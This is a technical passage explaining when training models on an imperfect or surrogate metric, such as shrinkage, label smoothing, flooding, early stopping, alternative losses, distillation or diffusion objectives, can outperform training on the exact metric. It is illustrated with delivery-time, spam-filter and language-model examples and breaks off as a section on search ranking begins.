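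λ = (p − 2) / (‖X‖² − p + 2)

This works as a penalty only if ‖X‖² is greater than p − 2. Below that, the formula reverses the signs of the averages, and estimating zero instead lowers the expected error further.

The simplest version of the guarantee assumes normally distributed errors with a known variance. James and Stein also treat an unknown variance and state a result for errors that are not normal. With only one or two quantities, no method beats the ordinary averages for every possible set of true values. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the predictions for a single unusual route may get worse.

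*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) extends the idea with a general method for estimating the best amount of shrinkage without knowing the true values. *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2025) constructs estimators that improve on the James–Stein formula.

Shrinking towards any fixed target carries the same guarantee, but *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) shows that the guarantee fails if the choice of target depends on the data. In the paper's example, a starship's crew want to send a probe to a space station. They know their ship's position X, a noisy estimate of the station's position, and each of them suggests shrinking X towards their own home planet. The planets lie evenly around the ship, so shrinking towards one of them at random is more likely to move the estimate away from the station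 than towards it. Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinkage is only as good as the prior information used to choose the target.

### An imperfect metric as a penalty

Any imperfect metric is the exact metric plus the difference between the two. In the earlier notation, where M̂(f) is a model's average score on the sample under the training metric,

M̂(f) = R̂(f) + [M̂(f) − R̂(f)]

The bracketed term penalises models that the imperfect metric rates as worse than they are and favours those it rates as better than they are.

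The second claim has content only if we specify which differences between metrics lower the variance. The identity holds for any two metrics, so on its own it would make every mistake in a metric a form of regularisation. But three of the four terms in the table of delivery metrics did harm, although each fits the identity as well as m² does.

For the single prediction m, calculus gives an answer. Suppose the difference D(m) depends on the prediction but not on the sample. At the minimum, 2(m − ȳ) + D′(m) = 0. A small change in ȳ therefore moves the prediction by

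1 / (1 + D″(m)/2)

times as much. If D curves upwards, as m² does, the prediction responds less to the sample. If D is a straight line, like −m, the response stays the same and the metric only adds bias. If D curves downwards, like −m²/2, the prediction responds more. A difference that also depends on the training labels can lower the variance in another way, by weakening the labels' pull on the model.

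To help, an imperfect metric must lower variance and keep bias small. There is no particular reason to expect an accidental mistake in a metric to do either. The identity also means that developers who know the exact metric could get the same benefit by adding the penalty on purpose, and they could weaken it as they collect more data. The second claim therefore doesn't justify leaving a metric wrong when a better one is available.

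### Noise in the inputs

Some standard training techniques deliberately make the metric imperfect to reduce overfitting. One adds random noise to each input but keeps the original label, so the metric scores the model's answer for a slightly altered input against the correct answer for the original.

A linear model with one feature shows the effect exactly. The model predicts wx for an input x with label y. If the noise ξ has mean zero and variance η², then

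E[(w(x + ξ) − y)²] = (wx − y)² + η²w²

So the noise acts as a ridge penalty on the coefficient w. If the input is always 1 and the noise variance is 1, this is the delivery example with m² added.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. For small noise and squared error, training with noisy inputs is equivalent to minimising

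squared error + η² × (average squared slope of the output with respect to the inputs)

Training therefore favours outputs that change little when the inputs change slightly. The derivation expands the network's output around the original input, which also produces a term containing second derivatives multiplied by the model's error. Bishop shows that, with plenty of data and a flexible enough network, this term vanishes at the minimum, up to smaller corrections. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) drops the same term because the model already fits the training points almost exactly.

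A penalty on slopes helps if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, but does harm where small changes matter, as when a single altered digit makes an account number invalid.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies how to train language models with plenty of computing power but little text. Randomly masking part of the input during training reduced overfitting, and the benefit added to that of strong weight decay. Masking required more computation, so it suits developers who lack text but not computing power.

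### Label smoothing

Cross-entropy rewards ever greater confidence in the given label, as in the Deep Bootstrap experiments. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) warns that this can cause overfitting, and proposes label smoothing as a remedy. With K possible labels, the method takes a small share ε of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all of them. The loss becomes

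(1 − ε) × (cross-entropy with the given label) + ε × (cross-entropy with the uniform distribution)

With two labels and ε = 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.95 instead of 1. A filter that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.20, while one that gives it 0.9999 has a loss of 0.46. The more confident filter scores worse even though it picks the correct label.

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the loss for two labels in a form that shows why this can lower the variance. Let z be the model's log-odds, which are zero when it considers both labels equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss equals

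0.9 × cross-entropy + 0.05 × log(2 + 2 cosh z)

The first term reduces the influence of each training label by a tenth. The second is a convex penalty that is lowest at z = 0. It depends on how confident the model is but not on which label is correct.

The harm from an imperfect metric depends on the goal. With unlimited data and a flexible model, a message whose true probability of being spam is q would get a predicted probability of 0.05 + 0.9q. This is wrong unless q is one half, but it is always on the same side of one half as q. The error would therefore matter to a provider who needs accurate probabilities, but not to one who cares only about the error rate.

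For image classification with 1,000 categories and ε = 0.1, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* reports that smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) reviews later findings that smoothing acts much like shrinkage in linear models, but that some amounts of smoothing make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Spreading the probability evenly across categories may also be a poor choice, because a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than a chair. *MaxSup* (2025) addresses another drawback, a collapse in the network's internal representations.

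A model can also learn from another model's imperfect answers. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter language model to imitate another of the same design and size, the held-out loss fell. A single model trained to imitate a combination of eight such models kept 83% of the combination's advantage.

### A floor under the training loss

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed a more direct method, which they call flooding. The developer chooses a floor b and replaces the training loss R̂ with

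|R̂ − b| + b

Above the floor, nothing changes. Below it, the metric gets worse as the training loss falls, so training pushes the loss back up. Written as the exact metric plus a difference, this is

R̂ + 2 × max(0, b − R̂)

The second term penalises a training score for being too good. In practice, the method applies the formula to each small batch of cases.

Ishida and colleagues prove that the flooded loss estimates the true risk with lower mean squared error than the ordinary training loss if the floor b is no higher than the true risk. For example, if the true risk is 0.30, the floor is 0.10 and the training loss is 0.02, the flooded loss is 0.18, which is closer to 0.30. However, the theorem applies to a model fixed in advance. Training selects a model by its loss on the sample, so the theorem doesn't show that flooding leads to a better model.

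The evidence for that comes from experiments. In one, a neural network learned to separate two overlapping groups from 100 training cases. Ishida and colleagues flipped some labels at random and chose the floor using separate validation data. The accuracies on new cases, averaged over ten trials, were:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Flooding | Average floor chosen for flooding |
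|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 92.1% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 0.32 |

The benefit and the best floor both increased with the noise. The higher floor is expected, because noise raises the loss of even the best possible model. Results on standard image collections were less consistent. With augmented data and a falling learning rate, flooding raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Without these additions, it made almost no difference (75.3% against 75.4%).

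### Early stopping

Some of these benefits are available without changing the metric. Early stopping keeps the exact metric but ends training before the learner has minimised it. If the company starts from m = 0 and follows the slope of the squared error in tiny steps, its prediction after training time t is

ȳ(1 − e^(−t))

Stopping training at t = 0.69 gives ȳ/2, the same prediction as adding the penalty m². In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) also found close similarities between penalties, early stopping and training with noise, and recommended penalties for most practical uses.

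*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that the risk of early stopping at training time 1/λ is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty λ. In the delivery example with λ = 1 and four deliveries, the excess risk is 0.53 for early stopping and 0.50 for ridge regression.

With several features, the two methods shrink different directions by different amounts. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the least-squares solution, and early stopping keeps 1 − e^(−ts). With λ and t both 1, ridge keeps 91% along a direction with variance 10, and early stopping keeps more than 99.9%. Along a direction with variance 0.1, both keep 9% to 10%. Early stopping is therefore equivalent to a ridge penalty with a different strength for each direction, as *On Regularization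 via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves for general data. The paper also notes that the best ordinary ridge penalty can be negative. This makes sense if something else, such as a large number of useless features, already shrinks the solution too much.

Whether early stopping or an explicit penalty such as ridge regression is better depends on how strict the comparison is. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true relationship is linear and proves that the excess risk of early stopping is always at most a constant times that of ridge. On some problems ridge is far worse, even with the best penalty, and its disadvantage grows with the sample size. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which is whether a method can nearly match the best achievable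 risk. In its setting, the best explicit penalty can do so, but early stopping can do so only in degenerate cases. The results are compatible because a method's risk can be within a constant factor of the best without nearly matching it.

Early stopping can also prevent the overconfidence that label smoothing addresses. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies classifiers with more parameters than training cases. Given enough data, their predicted probabilities are accurate with early stopping but inaccurate if training continues indefinitely.

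An experiment that compares an imperfect metric with an exact one should therefore also regularise the model trained on the exact metric. Otherwise, the imperfect metric may produce better results only because the other model trained for too long.

### Three reasons why a different metric may help

A model trained on an imperfect metric may also do better for reasons that have nothing to do with overfitting.

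First, an imperfect metric can be easier to optimise. Even if the right model scores best on the exact metric, the training method may be unable to find it. For example, gradient descent has no slope to follow when the metric is error rate.

The second reason is lower variance, as in the delivery example.

The third reason is that the exact metric may give the same score to models or attempts that differ, while a different metric can use information that the exact one leaves out. Two spam filters may both classify every training message correctly, and so have the same error rate, even though one gives the correct labels much higher probabilities. Or a reward may come only on completing a task, so that every attempt by a beginner scores zero.

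Only the second is regularisation in the strict sense, because it makes the result depend less on the particular sample. A metric that helps for the third reason often makes the result depend on more details of the sample.

One way to tell the reasons apart is to score both models on the training sample with the exact metric:

| Reason | Exact-metric score of the model trained on the imperfect metric | Effect of more data |
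|---|---|---|
| Easier optimisation | Better | The benefit can last even with unlimited data |
| Lower variance | Worse | The benefit shrinks, and a fixed bias eventually does harm |
| A signal where the exact metric has none | The same if the models were tied, better if the learner was stuck | New cases may break ties, but may not help a stuck learner |

If the learner has minimised the exact metric on the sample, no other model can score better there, so a better score from another model suggests that optimisation failed or stalled. In practice, more than one reason often applies, so the test shows only which effect is larger.

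Weight decay can help for different reasons in different settings. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that when language models are trained for about one pass over their text, weight decay lowers the training loss, which by this test means it makes optimisation easier. They also say that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where models were trained repeatedly on a small amount of text, strong weight decay did reduce overfitting, whatever the mechanism.

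The classification also depends on which metric counts as exact. Flooding raises the training loss, so a developer who wants low cross-entropy on new cases would attribute its benefit to lower variance. But Ishida and colleagues found that models trained with the best floor often still classified every training case correctly. A developer who cares only about the error rate would say that, in those cases, flooding selected among models with the same training error.

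## Training on a different loss from the one that is scored

For linear regression, statisticians can calculate when training on one loss gives better results under another, but for classifiers and language models the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Squared error against absolute error

Suppose a company predicts delivery times with a linear model that has p coefficients. It scores predictions by absolute error, so being two hours out is twice as bad as being one hour out. The noise ε in the delivery times has a double-exponential distribution with density ½e^(−|ε|), variance 2 and average absolute value 1. Extreme delays are more common under this distribution than under a normal distribution with the same variance.

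The company can train on absolute error (least absolute deviations) or squared error (least squares). In classical theory, absolute error is the better choice because it is the exact metric and, for this noise, minimising it gives the maximum-likelihood coefficients, which are those that make the observed data most probable. With few coefficients and many deliveries, these estimates have half the variance of the least-squares estimates.

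In 2013, El Karoui and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when the model has many coefficients. *Stability* (2013) summarises the result. The inputs are normally distributed, and p and the number of cases n both grow while the ratio κ = p/n stays fixed. The total error in the coefficients, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared errors, then settles at a fixed number r. For least squares with this noise, r² = 2κ/(1 − κ). For least absolute deviations, r and a second number c solve two equations:

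P(|ε + rZ| ≤ c) = κ

E[min(|ε + rZ|, c)²] = κr²

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of ε. The sum ε + rZ is the model's prediction error on a case it has not trained on, which combines the noise in that case with the errors in all the coefficients. Training reduces this prediction error on each case in the sample. Least squares multiplies it by 1 − κ. Least absolute deviations moves it towards zero by c, or to exactly zero if it is smaller than c, so the fitted model passes exactly through p of the n training cases.

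For this noise, the expected absolute error on a new case is

E|ε + rZ| = r√(2/π) + 2e^(r²/2) Φ(−r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This increases with r, so the method with the smaller r does better on new cases even when the score is absolute error. The same is true of any convex loss, because adding independent noise with mean zero never lowers its expected value. Solving the equations gives these average absolute errors:

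| Coefficients per case (p/n) | Training error, trained on absolute error | Training error, trained on squared error | Error on new cases, trained on absolute error | Error on new cases, trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.62 | 1.56 |

A model with the correct coefficients would have an error of 1. When there are half as many coefficients as deliveries in the sample, training on absolute error gives a lower absolute error on the sample than training on squared error, but a higher one on new deliveries. With 100 coefficients, the company should train on squared error if it has fewer than about 330 deliveries, and on absolute error if it has more.

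The penalties in the previous section lowered the variance by adding bias, but *Stability* points out that least squares is unbiased here and still has the lower variance. The same model is best under both losses because the noise is symmetric, so its mean equals its median. With skewed noise, squared error would estimate the mean and absolute error the median, so training on a different loss from the one that is scored would add bias.

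Which loss is better depends on the distribution of the sum ε + rZ. When κ is small, the double-exponential part, ε, dominates, and absolute error suits it. As κ grows, the normal part, rZ, brings the sum closer to normal noise, for which squared error is the better loss. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Donoho and Montanari, 2013) traces the extra noise to the estimation of many coefficients together, because errors in some of them affect the estimates of the rest.

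El Karoui and colleagues first derived the equations heuristically and supported them with simulations. Donoho and Montanari proved the result for smooth losses, which exclude absolute error, and El Karoui later extended the rigorous results beyond normally distributed inputs. The crossover near 0.3 also appeared in simulations with real inputs from a brain-imaging experiment. But the argument depends on the inputs varying at random in many directions, and *Stability* notes that a property the argument needs fails for fixed orthogonal designs.

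### The best loss for a given amount of data

Neither loss is the best possible when p/n is 0.5. Bean, Bickel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal M-estimation in high-dimensional regression*, showed how to compute a better one when the noise distribution is known. Bean (2013), in *High-dimensional regression*, sets out the method for noise with a log-concave density, a class that includes the normal and double-exponential distributions:

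1. Find the smallest r that any convex loss can achieve. It satisfies r²I(r) = p/n, where I(r) is the Fisher information of ε + rZ, a measure of how precisely one observation locates the centre of its distribution.
2. Work out f, the density of ε + rZ for that r.
3. Use the loss ρ(x) = max over y of [xy − y²/2 − r² log f(y)] − x²/2.

Training shrinks the errors on the sample, and the formula in step 3 corrects for this. Without the shrinkage, the natural loss would be −log f(x), the maximum-likelihood loss for the combined noise.

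For double-exponential noise, the resulting loss is rounded near zero, like squared error, and nearly linear for large errors, like absolute error. It approaches absolute error as p/n falls to zero. At p/n = 0.5, Bean gives an r of about 1.35, which corresponds to an absolute error of 1.52 on new cases. The absolute error is 1.56 for least squares and 1.62 for least absolute deviations. If the noise is normal, squared error is the best convex loss at every p/n below 1.

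Advani and Ganguli, in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, derive the same kind of loss differently and extend it to include a penalty on the coefficients. They describe it as a smoothed version of the usual likelihood-based loss, with more smoothing when there are fewer measurements per unknown. The best training loss therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the goal. A company could rarely use the formula directly, because it would need to know the noise distribution, and Bean and colleagues caution that real inputs will not always satisfy their assumptions.

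Changing the loss does not replace regularisation. *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) studies the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With many parameters and extreme values in the data, this loss can be suboptimal even when the threshold between small and large errors is optimally tuned, unless the learner also adds a penalty.

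### Margins

Classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample all have the same error rate there, but a surrogate loss can still distinguish between them by their margins.

Most classifiers compute a score f(x) and predict one label if it is positive and the other if it is negative. If the correct label y is written as +1 or −1, the margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Two common surrogate losses are

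- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy for two labels

Hinge loss keeps falling until the margin reaches 1, and logistic loss never stops falling.

A simple spam filter shows why a wide margin can help. Suppose each message has a suspicion score spread evenly between 0 and 10, and every message above some unknown cut-off is spam. The learner sees n labelled messages. Any threshold between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam message makes no training errors. For large n, the expected error rates on new messages are:

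| Threshold within the gap | Expected error rate | With 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| At one edge | 1/n | 1.00% |
| At a random point | 2/(3n) | 0.67% |
| In the middle | 1/(2n) | 0.50% |

A support vector machine chooses a boundary midway between the classes by combining hinge loss with a small penalty on large weights. Logistic loss has a similar effect without any penalty. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Soudry and colleagues proved that, when a linear classifier can separate the training cases perfectly, gradient descent on logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin.

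### What consistency guarantees

The usual theoretical justification for a surrogate is consistency. A model's regret under a given loss is its expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) defines a surrogate as consistent with a metric if every sequence of models whose surrogate regret approaches zero also has metric regret approaching zero. Hinge loss and logistic loss are both consistent with error rate when the learner can use any scoring function.

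As Pu and colleagues note, this describes only the limit, not how quickly the metric improves. If each message in a group has a 0.55 probability of being spam, the best prediction for all of them is "spam", with an error rate of 45%. A filter that gives them a spam probability of 0.4999 will label them all legitimate, with an error rate of 55%. Its logistic loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, but its error rate is 10 percentage points too high. A filter trained on a small sample can easily be this far from the minimum loss.

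Consistency can also fail when the learner can use only certain models. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example with three training cases at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, of which only the last is positive. The model has the form f(x) = x − b, so the learner can choose the threshold b but not the scale of the scores. Any b between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three cases correctly. Cross-entropy is lowest at b = 0.7, and hinge loss is lowest anywhere from 0.75 to 1, so minimising either loss misclassifies the positive case. Under both losses, increasing the margins of the two negative cases outweighs getting the positive one right. A learner that could also multiply the scores by a large number would avoid the mistake. A stricter property, called H-consistency, gives guarantees for a specified set of models instead of all possible ones.

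### Squared error for classification

*Sharp Guarantees and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary and Gaussian-Mixture Models* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2021) shows that squared error can be an excellent surrogate loss for classification, even though it penalises a model for being too clearly right. If the target is a margin of 1, a correct prediction with a margin of 3 has the same loss as a wrong one with a margin of −1. The paper studies linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs and a number of parameters proportional to the number of cases. It measures performance by the correlation between the estimated and true coefficients, which determines the error rate.

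When the labels follow a logistic model with moderately strong signal, squared error achieves at least 99.7% of the best correlation that any convex loss can reach, so logistic loss can do only slightly better, even though it is the maximum-likelihood choice for these data. Squared error becomes suboptimal when the signal is so strong that the inputs almost determine the labels. If each class is instead a normally distributed cluster, squared error is the best convex loss at every ratio of data to parameters above 1. These results are for training without an added penalty.

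### Training on accuracy directly

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate is necessary at all. Their method, EXACT, adds normal noise to the model's scores during training and maximises the expected accuracy of the noisy model. With two classes and noise of standard deviation σ in each score, the probability of a correct answer is

Φ((score of correct class − score of other class) / (√2 σ))

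This objective changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient methods can improve it. Training starts with a large σ and gradually reduces it, which brings the objective closer to ordinary accuracy.

They trained linear models on ten tabular datasets. Counting ties, EXACT had the highest training accuracy on nine of them but the highest test accuracy on only six. An implementation of logistic regression from a standard software library was best on seven. Comparisons with the researchers' own cross-entropy training include:

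| Dataset | Training accuracy, cross-entropy | Training accuracy, EXACT | Test accuracy, cross-entropy | Test accuracy, EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder bands | 80.3% | 87.4% | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| Car | 94.5% | 96.7% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Adult | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| Mice protein | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

On the first two datasets, training on the surrogate gave lower accuracy than a linear model could have achieved. Most, but not all, of the training advantage on cylinder bands held on new cases. On the mice data, both methods fitted the sample perfectly, but training with cross-entropy produced the better model. Consistency offers little protection in these conditions because a linear model cannot represent every pattern.

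In image classification with neural networks, EXACT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it beat cross-entropy by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all three optimisers tested. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than cross-entropy with two optimisers and 1.1 points less accurate with the third. Cross-entropy therefore has no general advantage over accuracy as a training objective when gradient methods can optimise accuracy.

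### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the best-known comparison of a more relevant objective with a less relevant one. It compares logistic regression with naive Bayes. Both can produce the same kind of spam filter, which adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold, but they choose the weights differently.

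Logistic regression maximises the probability of the labels given the words, which is called discriminative training. Naive Bayes is generative, meaning that it models the labels and the words together. It maximises

log P(label, words) = log P(label | words) + log P(words)

The extra term measures how well the model predicts which words appear in messages, and the email provider has no use for that. Naive Bayes also assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word appears independently of the others.

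Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently within each class, which causes errors that more data will not remove. Suppose "wire" and "transfer" always appear together and the pair doubles the odds of spam, while "invoice" cuts the odds to a third. If a message contains all three words and the odds start out even, the correct odds of spam are 2 to 3, so the message is probably legitimate. Naive Bayes doubles the odds twice, once for "wire" and once for "transfer", and gets 4 to 3 in favour of spam.

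Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But they also showed that, under certain conditions, the number of training cases naive Bayes needs to get close to the error rate it would have with unlimited data grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Their corresponding bound for logistic regression grows linearly.

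The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately. By the same argument as the bound for a list of candidates, about 2,100 spam messages are enough to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 words in spam, all to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a million words, about 3,500 messages are enough.

On 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes often did better with few training cases, and logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as the number of cases grew. In some of the smaller datasets, the data ran out before this happened. This is the same trade-off between bias and variance as with penalties.

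The generative model has no such bias when its assumptions are correct. Efron calculated in 1975 that if the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression is typically one half to two thirds as efficient as the generative method, so it needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many cases to do equally well.

*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for text classification with transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. It found that there are still two regimes, one favouring each approach, but the pattern differs between architectures and training methods.

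### Soft labels from a teacher

Developers can also replace the labels. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each label, rather than from the observed labels. If a message is labelled "spam" but the teacher gives it a 70% chance of being spam, the student's training target is 0.7 instead of 1.

Menon and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the benefit as a reduction in variance. Imagine first a teacher that knows the true probabilities. An observed label is a random draw from these probabilities, so it adds noise to the training loss. If L is the student's loss on a case with input x and a randomly drawn label, then

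Var(L) = Var(E[L | x]) + E[Var(L | x)]

The second term is the noise from the labels. The perfect teacher removes it by replacing L with its average, E[L | x]. This training metric scores almost every case differently than the observed label would, but leaves every model's expected loss over the whole workload unchanged.

Real teachers are inaccurate, which adds bias. Suppose the student has to estimate one probability, the chance that a certain type of message is spam. The true value is 0.8, and a fixed teacher always answers 0.7. With n observed labels, the expected squared errors are:

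| Labels n | Observed labels only (0.16/n) | Teacher only | Equal mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0160 | 0.0100 | 0.0065 |
| 16 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0100 | 0.0029 |

The inaccurate teacher is better than the observed labels when there are fewer than 16 labels. Averaging the two halves the teacher's bias and cuts the variance from the labels to a quarter, so the mixture is the best of the three options with 10 or 16 labels. With 100 labels, the student does best using the labels alone.

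The same reasoning explains why a more accurate classifier can be a worse teacher. Another teacher that outputs 0.99 also correctly classifies these messages as spam, but its squared error is 0.036, more than three times that of the teacher that outputs 0.7. Menon and colleagues therefore judge teachers by the quality of their probabilities rather than their accuracy.

The calculation treats the teacher as fixed in advance. A teacher trained on the same small sample may have memorised the sample's noisy labels and would pass them on to the student. Distillation can still help then, as when Kim and colleagues trained a language model to imitate another of the same size. But the variance argument for a perfect teacher doesn't directly apply to such cases.

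### Diffusion and autoregressive language models

Language models offered what looked like a large-scale demonstration that an imperfect metric can prevent overfitting. Most are autoregressive: they learn to predict the next token, and their loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the text. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in missing tokens:

1. Draw a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
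2. Hide each token in the sequence with probability r.
3. Predict the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, before and after.
4. Add up the cross-entropy over the hidden tokens and divide by r.

The expected value of this diffusion loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. The model can be viewed as revealing the tokens in a random order. The loss averages −log p over the possible orders, while the exact negative log-likelihood is −log of the average p. If one order gives a sentence a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.4, the average loss is 1.61, but the exact value is −log 0.25, or 1.39. A developer who wants a high likelihood for new text therefore trains an autoregressive model on the exact metric and a diffusion model on an imperfect one.

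Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on small amounts of repeated text. With 100 million different tokens, the losses on held-out text were:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass, at the size recommended for one pass | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result | 3.71 (50 passes) | 3.55 (500 passes) |

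The autoregressive models overfitted with further training, while the diffusion models were still improving at the highest number of passes tested. Since the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the model's true loss, the true advantage may be larger than 0.16. The best diffusion model also did better on most question-answering and language tests, scoring 69% on a set of science questions against 58% for the best autoregressive model.

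*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar crossover at a larger scale. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matched autoregressive model when both trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes over the data. The crossover came later with more or better data and earlier with larger models.

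### The objective or the data augmentation?

These results do not show that the inexact loss prevents overfitting, because diffusion training also hides different tokens on every pass, so the model rarely sees the same input twice. An autoregressive model could also use this form of data augmentation.

Both groups thought that random masking alone was not enough. When Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some input tokens from autoregressive models, or randomly dropped some connections between tokens, the models still overfitted. Training an autoregressive model on several orderings of the tokens helped. With 16 orderings, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion, which suggests that the variety of prediction tasks matters. Ni and colleagues found that noise improved autoregressive models but did not close the gap with diffusion. They credited diffusion's advantage to learning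 in any order, more computation and built-in augmentation.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, and separated the masking from the diffusion loss. Their average scores on six language tests were:

| Training method | Average score |
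|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive with diffusion-style masking of the input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Masking the input while still training the model to predict the next token produced nearly all of diffusion's advantage. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units during training, improved the results more than diffusion did, as did raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.5.

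It is unclear why masking worked here but not for Prabhudesai and colleagues, since the two experiments differed in how they hid tokens, how much text they used and how large the models were. The masking rate also matters. Gao and colleagues found that 10% did not fully prevent overfitting, while 30% did.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared the two kinds of model with equally strong weight decay. For models with 257 million parameters and 100 million different tokens, the held-out losses were:

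| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the usual setting, diffusion had a clear advantage, as in the earlier studies. With strong weight decay, the two losses were close at this size and two others. Most of the original gap came from comparing diffusion with an autoregressive model that had too little regularisation. This does not prove that autoregressive training is better, because the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound and the researchers had tuned the weight decay for autoregressive models.

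Masking still helped autoregressive models trained with strong weight decay. The researchers trained on the exact loss plus λ times the next-token loss on a masked copy of the text. This lowered the held-out loss at every model size and for every random seed. The drop was about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 (from 3.347 to 3.317) for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the benefit with 200 to 400 million tokens was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

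The largest improvements on individual tokens often came where the next token was common, such as "and" or a comma, but the preceding text contained rare names, broken words or web markup. This fits the researchers' explanation that masking makes it harder for a model to memorise distinctive contexts. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested several other kinds of augmentation with the usual autoregressive loss and architecture, including randomly replacing tokens and predicting tokens further ahead. Some of the mechanisms borrowed from diffusion worked, while others failed or interfered with each other.

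## Search ranking: training on one measure and testing on another

Search ranking allows a cleaner test of whether an imperfect metric can help. Researchers can train one version of a ranker on measure X and another on measure Y, keep everything else fixed, and score both on X. If the version trained on Y scores higher, X was not the best measure to train on, even though it was the one being tested.

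A ranker scores each document for a query and sorts the documents by score. It computes the score from features such as how often the query words appear in the document and how many pages link to it. The training data consist of queries, each with documents that people have judged relevant or irrelevant, or graded for relevance on a scale.

### Measures of a ranking

Let rel(r) be 1 if the document at rank r is relevant and 0 if not, and let R be the number of relevant documents. Precision at k is the share of the top k results that are relevant:

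P@k = (1/k) Σ rel(r), for r from 1 to k

Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document and averages these values:

AP = (1/R) Σ rel(r) × P@r

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, uses grades. A document of grade g at rank r contributes

(2^g − 1) / log₂(r + 1)

NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum any ordering could give. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten results. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document.

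Suppose a query has 20 documents, 5 of them relevant. Engine A puts the relevant ones at ranks 1, 2, 11, 12 and 13, and engine B puts them at ranks 8, 9, 18, 19 and 20.

| Measure | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.60 | 0.19 |
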